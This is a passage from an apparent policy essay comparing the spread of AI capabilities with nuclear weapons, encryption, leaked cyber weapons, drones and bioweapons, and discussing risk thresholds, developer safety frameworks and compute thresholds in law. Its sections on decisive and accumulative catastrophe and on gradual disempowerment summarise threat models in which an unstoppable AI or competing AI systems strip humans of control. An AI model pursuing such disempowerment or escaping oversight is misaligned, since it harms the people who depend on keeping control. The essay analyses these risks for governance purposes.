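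The plan also depends on maintainers having time for this work. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It set up a dedicated security team only in May 2026, when it announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security (The PHP Foundation, 2026). In November, the PHP project had to fix another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, though all of these required unusual settings to exploit (Infosecurity Magazine, *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

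The PHP team lost some of the time because it tried to reach consensus on a repair that wouldn't break other people's software, and the discussions repeatedly stalled. It now plans to decide such cases by majority vote and to involve the foundation's leaders earlier, according to Root.cz's Czech-language report *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*. The team had known about the weakness since 2024, so a faster decision could have saved more time than the few months that withholding a frontier model usually provides.

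## What earlier technologies show

Withholding a frontier model may give defenders a few months. Restrictions on nuclear weapons have held for much longer, and only nine countries have the bomb 81 years after Hiroshima. But American limits on exporting encryption software collapsed nine years after a strong encryption program was first released free on the internet. People on either side of the argument about restricting AI can cite a precedent, but how useful it is depends on whether AI shares the features that produced the outcome.

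### Nuclear weapons

At a press conference on March 21, 1963, President Kennedy said the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to 10 by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. He was explaining why he kept negotiating for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected this spread "unless we are successful", according to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project. People often cite his remarks as a forecast that failed, leaving out that condition. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

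The nine nuclear states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counted 31 countries that had at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, including 17 that launched weapons programmes and 10 that acquired weapons. South Africa is the only one of those 10 that no longer has them, having dismantled its six warheads.

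The scarce ingredient in a nuclear bomb is fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, specialised plants to make. Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread early. Scarcity doesn't fully explain why so few states have the bomb, because Pakistan and North Korea got it with modest means. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. American and Soviet security guarantees made a bomb less necessary. After India's test in 1974, exporters tightened their rules on nuclear equipment. Sanctions, and Israeli air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria, made a secret programme riskier. Robichaud thinks the growing norm against having the bomb may have mattered even more.

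The warnings probably helped to limit proliferation. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear power makes a state more technically able to build a bomb, but also makes outsiders more likely to detect a weapons programme and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Governments created much of this pressure because they feared that reactors would spread the bomb, so the warnings may look wrong now partly because governments acted on them.

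No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the non-proliferation regime did much less to limit how many warheads the existing nuclear powers built, and it is weakening. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

Some defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty say that how fast the bomb spreads matters as much as how many states have it, according to a commentary in Taipei Times (2024). Ten states acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2006, about one every seven years. By comparison, open-weight AI models have recently been only a few months behind the most capable models at hacking.

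### The Khan network

Nuclear technology had a black market too. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, acquired secret European designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He built a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), this network began selling as well as buying. Iran became its first major customer in 1987. Iraq received an offer in 1990 and suspected a trap. Khan eventually admitted supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea, though Laufer (2005) warns that the full extent of his dealings is unknown.

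In the late 1990s, Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, enough to make uranium for more than ten bombs a year. Each machine had about 100 different components, so Libya's suppliers needed roughly a million parts from workshops in several countries. In October 2003, British and American intelligence agencies had a ship carrying some of these parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later, before it had received all the parts for a single machine from that order.

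Libya had received a bomb design about two years earlier. The documents included drawings for 95–97% of the weapon, and Libya reportedly gave them to inspectors in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

The design was easier to deliver than the centrifuges, roughly as model weights are easier to deliver than AI chips. But AI looks harder to contain than nuclear technology. Libya couldn't do much with its drawings without uranium, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can rent a computer and run them the same day. A smuggled chip also works on arrival, while a centrifuge is useless until thousands of others are running alongside it.

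Enforcement was slow even with a physical bottleneck. Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but the United States had other priorities in Pakistan and incomplete information about his network. Meanwhile, Iran used his designs to skip many difficult research steps.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is mathematics, so there was no material for a government to control. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and, for much of the 1990s, generally let companies export only weak versions with keys of 40 bits. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion. In 1997, a Berkeley student named Ian Goldberg found one in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. A 128-bit key has

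$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{40}} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

times as many possibilities, which puts it out of reach of any such search.

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters also exported the program's code as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, which gave foreign buyers many alternatives to American products.

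The government also proposed that encryption products include a way for officials to read private messages. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive action with ending most of these restrictions. The government removed most of the export limits in January 2000. Encryption then became the basis of online shopping and banking.

Criminals also use encryption, and police forces have complained for decades about messages they can't read. No one has a convincing estimate of the total harm. One harm from the American export restriction itself is clearer. In 2015, 15 years after the law changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates into using the weak keys the law had encouraged for export.

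Encryption software is the closest precedent for openly released model weights, because both are files that anyone can copy. However, an encryption program small enough to print on a T-shirt runs on any computer, whereas the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Encryption also mostly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders.

### Stolen and resold cyber weapons

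The US National Security Agency (NSA) spent years exploiting a secret Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue. Finding such a flaw took rare skill, but using the finished tool took much less. Microsoft fixed the flaw on March 14, 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool a month later.

On May 12, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On June 27, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which began in Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world. The White House estimated that it did more than $10 billion of damage. A free patch had been available for 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. NotPetya could also spread with stolen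 passwords, so the patch alone wouldn't have stopped it everywhere.

The tools had begun to spread before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016, possibly after capturing them during an American attack. A spy agency that uses a cyber weapon risks giving its target a copy. An AI company that sells access to its model runs a similar risk, because customers can train their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation.

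Private companies also sell hacking tools legally. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. The vendors usually say they sell only to governments and only for fighting crime and terrorism, but investigators have found their spyware on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians.

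Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced the spread of Coruna, a set of 23 attacks on iPhones, well beyond the kind of customer surveillance vendors say they serve. In February 2025, Google captured parts of it in use by a customer of a surveillance company. By July, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same tools against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and in December they appeared on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. The Russian group attacked only selected users in one area, while the criminals behind the fake sites, who operated from China, attacked iPhone users anywhere and looked for cryptocurrency to steal.

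It is unclear how Coruna changed hands, though Google suspects a second-hand market. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) reported that the security company iVerify called the criminals' campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones and saw similarities with tools from hackers affiliated with the US government. All three groups Google observed were using old tools. Coruna worked only on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1, so anyone who had installed later updates was safe from it. Apple had replaced that version more than a year before Google first saw the tools.

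Good defences can also make new weapons more expensive. In 2019 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for an undisclosed way into an iPhone, and in 2024 it offered up to $7 million. This is an encouraging precedent for AI defence, because the price rose even though knowledge about attacks kept spreading.

Another encouraging example from Kapoor and Narayanan is automated tools that look for software flaws by feeding programs huge amounts of odd input. These tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them for free. Defenders paid for most of their development and got more out of them than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own software. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the arrival of internet worms was much rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. In the PHP emergency, finding the flaws with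 AI didn't get the repair installed quickly, which also limits how far their example applies.

### Armed drones

Before 2011, only the United States, Israel and Britain had armed drones, according to a count by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann. Another 18 countries acquired them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2020), by the same researchers, found that autocracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones once China began exporting them.

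The main restriction on armed drone sales was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries that generally refuse to sell missiles or drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States turned away even friendly buyers such as Jordan, which went to China, a non-member. The United States loosened its interpretation of the agreement in 2020, but by then Turkey was selling a smaller drone that fell below the limit. The Center for a New American Security credits Turkey with about 65% of armed drone sales since 2018.

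Non-state groups got armed drones without going through the arms market. Islamic State bought hobby drones and fitted them with small bombs, and an American general described one day in the battle for Mosul when 70 drones were in the air. The Houthis in Yemen built larger drones with Iranian help. American warships have used missiles costing about $2 million each to shoot down Houthi drones that cost a few thousand dollars.

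China weakened restrictions on military drone exports by staying outside them and selling its own drones. Chinese open-weight models weaken American limits on AI in a similar way, but the effect is stronger because users can copy a released model, while China has to build another drone for each new customer.

The next step is weapons that choose their own targets. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) doubts that anyone can prevent the spread of simple AI in small drones. He thinks large, coordinated swarms might be containable because, although the software is easy to copy, building the hardware takes the resources of a large organisation. But the major powers would have to cooperate, and when he wrote, eight years of United Nations talks had produced almost no agreement.

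### Chemical and biological weapons

Treaties ban both kinds of weapon. Trager thinks these bans were easier to agree on because some powerful countries considered the weapons less effective than others they had. The Soviet Union still violated the treaty by running a huge biological weapons programme. Trager argues that the ban probably reduced the importance of these weapons anyway, partly because scientists can't admit to working on them.

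Lack of skill has been the main obstacle for terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried to make biological weapons for several years, but none of its attempts is known to have killed anyone. In one 1993 attempt, it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the subway attack, but the cult never managed the mass production it had planned.

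The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same obstacle in state programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she describes how Soviet scientists needed years to reproduce an anthrax weapon at a new site, even with written instructions and experienced colleagues from the old one, because much of the knowledge they needed was tacit.

The need for tacit knowledge does little to stop someone who already has it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax for the US Army. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

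These cases support the view that novices would struggle to carry out a biological attack, but they are a weaker guide to the future than the nuclear cases. AI might provide some of the troubleshooting that Aum lacked, which would weaken the barrier that stopped Aum, whereas it can't supply a country with uranium.

### How long ordinary technologies take

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied technologies more typical than weapons, including railways, telephones, electricity and personal computers. For *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they gathered data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred when each country began to use a technology from the later growth in its use. On average, countries began using a technology 45 years after its invention.

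The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened a great deal. Comin and Hobijn put it at more than a century for steam and motor ships and under 20 years for personal computers. On average, the lag was about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. It can't keep shrinking at that rate, because it can't fall below zero, but the trend suggests that a new technology now reaches most countries within years.

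In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got a new technology (availability), while falling further behind in how much they used it (adoption). A country may have its first users of an AI model within days of release, yet take decades to use AI as heavily as the leading countries do.

### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough judgements from the cases above and the evidence on AI in earlier sections.

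| | Physical bottleneck | Ease of copying | Need for tacit skill | Cost trend | Speed of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong (fissile material) | Easy for designs, very hard for plants | High | Still very expensive | No reliable defence, so states rely on deterrence |
| Encryption | None | Very easy | Low for users | Fell to almost nothing | Police adapted over decades |
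| Cyber weapons | None | Very easy | High to invent, lower to reuse | New ones rising, old ones cheap | Days to months for a repair, often years to reach everyone |
| Armed drones | Moderate for large ones, weak for small ones | Moderate | Moderate | Steep fall for small ones | Slow, and often dearer than the attack |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Weak to moderate | Limited, though pathogens multiply | High | Falling for DNA synthesis | Months to years for a new vaccine |
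| AI chips | Strong, but smugglers get round controls | Very hard | High to make, low to use | Falling for a given amount of computation | Years to build export controls |
| AI model weights | Weak (hardware to run them) | Very easy | Low to moderate | Falling fast | No recall after release |
| Harmful use of AI | Depends on the harm | Easy for fraud, hard for biology | Low for fraud, high for biology | Falling | Hours for a browser, years for a water plant |

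No single technology in the table matches AI as a whole. The factories that make advanced chips are as hard to reproduce as enrichment plants and even fewer in number, so nuclear controls are a reasonable precedent for limiting who can train the largest models. But chips have millions of lawful uses, and they don't emit radiation that inspectors could use to find them.

Released weights are much closer to encryption software and EternalBlue. Once either was on the internet, governments could only change how people prepared for it. Weights that stay on a developer's servers are more like the NSA's tools before they were stolen, and can remain secret for years if the developer guards them well.

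The best comparison for misuse depends on the harm. AI-assisted hacking resembles earlier hacking, where a patch stops an attack but many people install it late. An AI-assisted biological attack resembles Aum's efforts, because skill and materials are the main barriers. Drones are a good comparison for surveillance and military AI because, like them, they spread through suppliers who compete for customers.

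The table also leaves out a difference in demand. Most governments could decide they were safer without nuclear weapons, but very few governments or companies will decide they are better off without capable software. A norm against having it would therefore be much harder to build, though a norm against particular uses is more likely to succeed.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who favour the nuclear analogy usually start with training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, since each depends on an input that is difficult to produce and governments could regulate. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. The paper describes one campus, powered by a nuclear plant, with a capacity of 960 megawatts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds the nuclear regime useful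 because states make commitments in a treaty and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they keep them.

Robichaud supports the analogy more cautiously. He accepts that there is no agreement yet on which AI activities are unsafe, so inspectors wouldn't know what to look for. But he notes that the early nuclear rules were weak too, and that governments took three decades and several shocks to strengthen them. Defenders of the analogy also draw lessons from it beyond which institutions to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, points out that serious people in the 1940s proposed giving an international body control over atomic energy, which makes an ambitious proposal for AI look less absurd. The failure of the American version, the Baruch Plan, is also a warning against proposals that lock in one country's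 lead.

Critics of the nuclear comparison think the differences are more important. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Uranium and plutonium met this condition. Chips meet it only temporarily, because smugglers move them, rivals learn to make them and better algorithms reduce the number needed. AI also has many ordinary uses, and a slightly worse model is still useful, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb changes a country's international position.

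*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can treat any they find as a problem. By contrast, the same AI model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. Private companies also lead AI development. In 2023, they built 51 notable models, while governments built two.

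Inspectors can detect nuclear material at a border but not chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Time is another difficulty, since even a supporter of AI inspections thinks the institutions might take "years or decades" to build.

Much of the dispute over the nuclear analogy arises because supporters are mostly describing how a developer trains a new frontier model, while critics are mostly describing models that already exist. Both sides have a good case about the part they describe, though the critics' is stronger. The analogy offers little help with dangerous capabilities already in open-weight models. It could matter more for the next jump in ability, if that jump really does need a huge cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation, so a regime that watched only the largest clusters might miss a developer that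 catches up.

Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from agreements that limit behaviour. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, without limiting the ships themselves. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials saw less of this theft for a while, but by 2018 they were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Such agreements also don't directly restrain terrorists or fraud crews, who never signed them.

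The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without permission, a precedent that appeals to both camps. Each country was safer if the other had the locks, and AI safeguards could be worth sharing with a rival for the same reason.

### Which cases get chosen

Advocates can largely determine what history seems to show about restricting a technology by choosing which cases to cite. Opponents of restriction tend to cite encryption, because the software turned out to be valuable and the controls now look silly. Supporters point to nuclear weapons, which spread less than people feared. Both cases were picked for their outcomes, so they aren't a representative sample.

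Even within one case, how far a technology seems to have spread depends on which countries one counts. By Bleek's figures, 10 of the 17 countries that launched a nuclear weapons programme succeeded, or 59%. Of the 31 that at least explored the idea, 32% succeeded. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, about 5% have ever had the bomb. Nuclear weapons can therefore look hard to stop or almost perfectly contained, depending on whether one uses the first figure or the last. The 17 are probably the best comparison for AI, because so many countries and companies are actively trying to develop it.

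Some outcomes are also harder to see than others. A leak such as EternalBlue is widely reported, while a secret weapon that never leaked remains unknown. Comin and Hobijn studied technologies that eventually spread widely, so their 45-year average leaves out inventions that hardly spread. Failed restrictions may be easier to remember than restrictions on things that few people wanted.

With only five historical cases and at least five features that might explain them, nobody can isolate the effect of any one feature. Nuclear weapons, for example, differ from encryption in their bottleneck, cost, usefulness and destructive power. The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims. Robichaud cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, in which the great majority of studies wrongly treated the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as inevitable. A consensus that a technology will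 spread therefore deserves some suspicion. The claim that AI capabilities spread has better support than those forecasts had, because it rests partly on models that people have already downloaded.

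## Whether the risk grows gradually or arrives at a threshold

As capabilities spread, the harm from fraud and fake nudes grows roughly in step with the number of people misusing AI. But a hundred people who each get most of the way to a working pathogen cause no outbreak, while one person who gets all the way might start a pandemic. People who worry mainly about fraud and fake nudes want governments to track the damage and respond steadily, while those who worry mainly about pathogens or attacks on power grids want strict rules that take effect when an AI system gains a particular dangerous ability.

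### Abilities that change the risk suddenly

The earlier example of a 32-step attack supports the threshold view. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in less than 0.1% of attempts. At 90% it completes 3% of attempts, and at 99% it completes 72%. A gradual improvement in the model's success rate per step can therefore take an attacker from almost certain failure to likely success. AISI saw a jump like this between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its hardened company network.

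If the risk arrives at a threshold, strict rules should take effect when the ability appears. Rules that start earlier get in the way of useful work without preventing anything, and rules that start later may come too late to stop the only attack that matters.

A test score can jump without the risk jumping too. A new ability sharply changes the risk only if it was the last important thing the attacker lacked. For the criminal who broke into 600 firewalls, the missing thing might have been a model that could reliably exploit software flaws. A model as good as o3 at virology does much less for someone without a laboratory.

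### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock brings it down. Systems below superhuman level could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, but they are unlikely to cause the decisive one she describes, which begins with one AI that nobody can stop.

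Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it hard for people to agree on facts, hackers get in through household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives this until an AI-driven attack blacks out power grids on three continents. Fragile markets collapse, governments that have lost their citizens' trust can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

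So even when the risk accumulates gradually, the failure comes suddenly. Suppose a country's emergency teams can deal with 100 serious cyber incidents a week. If the number rises from 60 to 95, the teams are busier but still respond to every incident. If it rises by another ten, to 105, five incidents a week go unanswered, and after a year the backlog is 260. This threshold is set by the country's capacity to respond, so no test of an AI model would reveal it.

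Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and argues that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. But she lists the warning signs of an approaching collapse as an open research question, so a government that collected all the right data might still not recognize that a collapse was near. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development, and separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators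 watch for risks to the whole banking system.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of human influence that could happen without an attack or an AI plotting to take power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human labour.

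In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. An office worker can buy coffee at a café because an employer needs her work and pays for it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the employer no longer needs her. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge lose business to firms that don't, which can then spend some of their profits on lobbying against restrictions.

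Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but lose control over what the economy is for. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

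The argument relies on AI that outcompetes people in almost every role, which a system below superhuman level doesn't do. As long as employers need people for much of the work, those people keep some wages and bargaining power. But one part of the process, the loss of human skills, could start earlier. If people expect AI to take over a skill, they may stop learning it and employers may stop teaching it, which makes AI more necessary later.

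Some early evidence fits this worry. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite Bank of Korea figures showing that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank couldn't separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. They also cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, in which an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved practice scores. After the students lost access, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI tools. The experiment shows that a badly designed tool can interfere with learning, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will lose control of its economy.

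Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the risk worse but none that holds it back, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful resistance. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing power against any resistance. The two sides disagree about whether the resistance or the companies' power is stronger, and neither has measured this.

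Events in 2026 suggest that resistance can work quickly when the harm is visible. xAI restricted Grok within weeks of the outcry over sexualised images, and several Chinese developers weakened their models' hacking abilities while their government considered an export ban. When the hiring of young people falls slowly, opponents have no single event to organise around, so I would not expect resistance to work as quickly.

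Jedlička also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an abrupt social break before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank will fail, and their withdrawals make it fail. Gradual technical progress could therefore produce sudden political change, and forecasts based only on AI capabilities would miss it.

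*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems rather than one. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after AI is in use, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. A developer can do little about this risk by testing a single model before release.

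### How developers' thresholds work

Developers write their own rules about when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

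A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level. The ability may have appeared suddenly, but the evidence took weeks to gather. Companies also need a rule for that period of uncertainty, and OpenAI sensibly treated the model as dangerous while it was still testing.

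OpenAI's framework largely ignores gradual harm. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A steady rise in fraud would fail the last condition, because it is slow and a bank can compensate its customers. Gradual disempowerment might be impossible to remedy, but nobody knows how to measure it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI making disinformation testing voluntary.

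Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties stronger safeguards to dangerous abilities. In May 2025, the company strengthened protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

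OpenAI has a related clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Both companies have a reasonable point, since holding back a model does less good when customers can get the same ability from a careless rival. But this also means that the least careful capable developer can weaken everyone else's thresholds, even though the ability is just as dangerous after the rival's release and more people have it.

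In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used a different trigger, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. This is practical because a developer can estimate that amount before training begins, when there is no model to test.

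| Law | Training computation | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ operations | Officials can also designate less computation-heavy models | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Fullest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
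| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

These thresholds are meant to cover the most dangerous models, but reaching a given capability takes less computation every year. Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train the first model with some dangerous ability. If the required computation halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, another developer could reach the same ability below California's threshold after about 19 months and below the EU's after about 45.

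It can happen much sooner. Epoch AI estimated an elevenfold reduction in computation for Moonshot within six months of GPT-5. The same reduction would take a model from $10^{26}$ operations to about $9 \times 10^{24}$, below all three thresholds. The revenue conditions widen the gap, since a small company that reproduces the ability may escape most of the American duties even if it uses a lot of computation.

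A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then apply to more and more harmless models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that governments be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value, and mentions the number of users as an alternative measure. The EU's power to designate models individually is useful for the same reason, though officials have to notice the model first.

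Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem, because they apply to a dangerous ability no matter how little computation produced it. But OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI, so it doesn't apply if another company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability.

### How little computation some harms need

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, tested how badly rules based on computation fit everyday misuse. He collected test results for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and calculated how large a model had to be to reach a given average.

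The model size needed to score 35% on the leaderboard fell about tenfold in a year, probably from 2024 to 2025, since the paper's web sources date from May 2025. A score of 35% was respectable, because the best model scored only 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests, in which case the size needed for a useful model would have fallen less.

He then estimated how much computation someone would need to run several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, deceptive emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, using models of under 30 billion parameters. To keep the scale realistic, he based it on past cases, such as a network of automated accounts that published roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit referendum. He divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computation needed to generate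 each piece on an Nvidia V100 chip, and varied uncertain details such as post length and image quality.

Most of the estimates fell within what one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could do, and American export rules restricted neither. Ten V100s would have covered the highest estimate for every campaign. Puri says someone could buy such a system on eBay for thousands of dollars.

The models are also likely to fall below the legal thresholds. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore need

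$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about a third of the EU threshold.

To see whether stricter limits on computation would help, Puri measured how much computation five ordinary uses of AI needed: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. The computation for a single biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also block all five ordinary uses.

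Puri measured the cost of producing the material but not whether it would deceive anyone. Fifty thousand posts may change very few votes, and he concedes nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for every campaign. But other researchers have found that people often can't recognise fake voices and faces from small models, so his result is fairly convincing for fraud and impersonation. He also accepts that limits on computation can help where the harm depends on enormous scale, as with mass surveillance or large drone swarms.

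### Ten small increases

Another way that gradual risk escapes a threshold is through repeated judgements about marginal risk. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each correctly finds that its own model makes some harm only 5% more likely than the models already available. If the starting risk is $R_0$, the risk after all ten releases is

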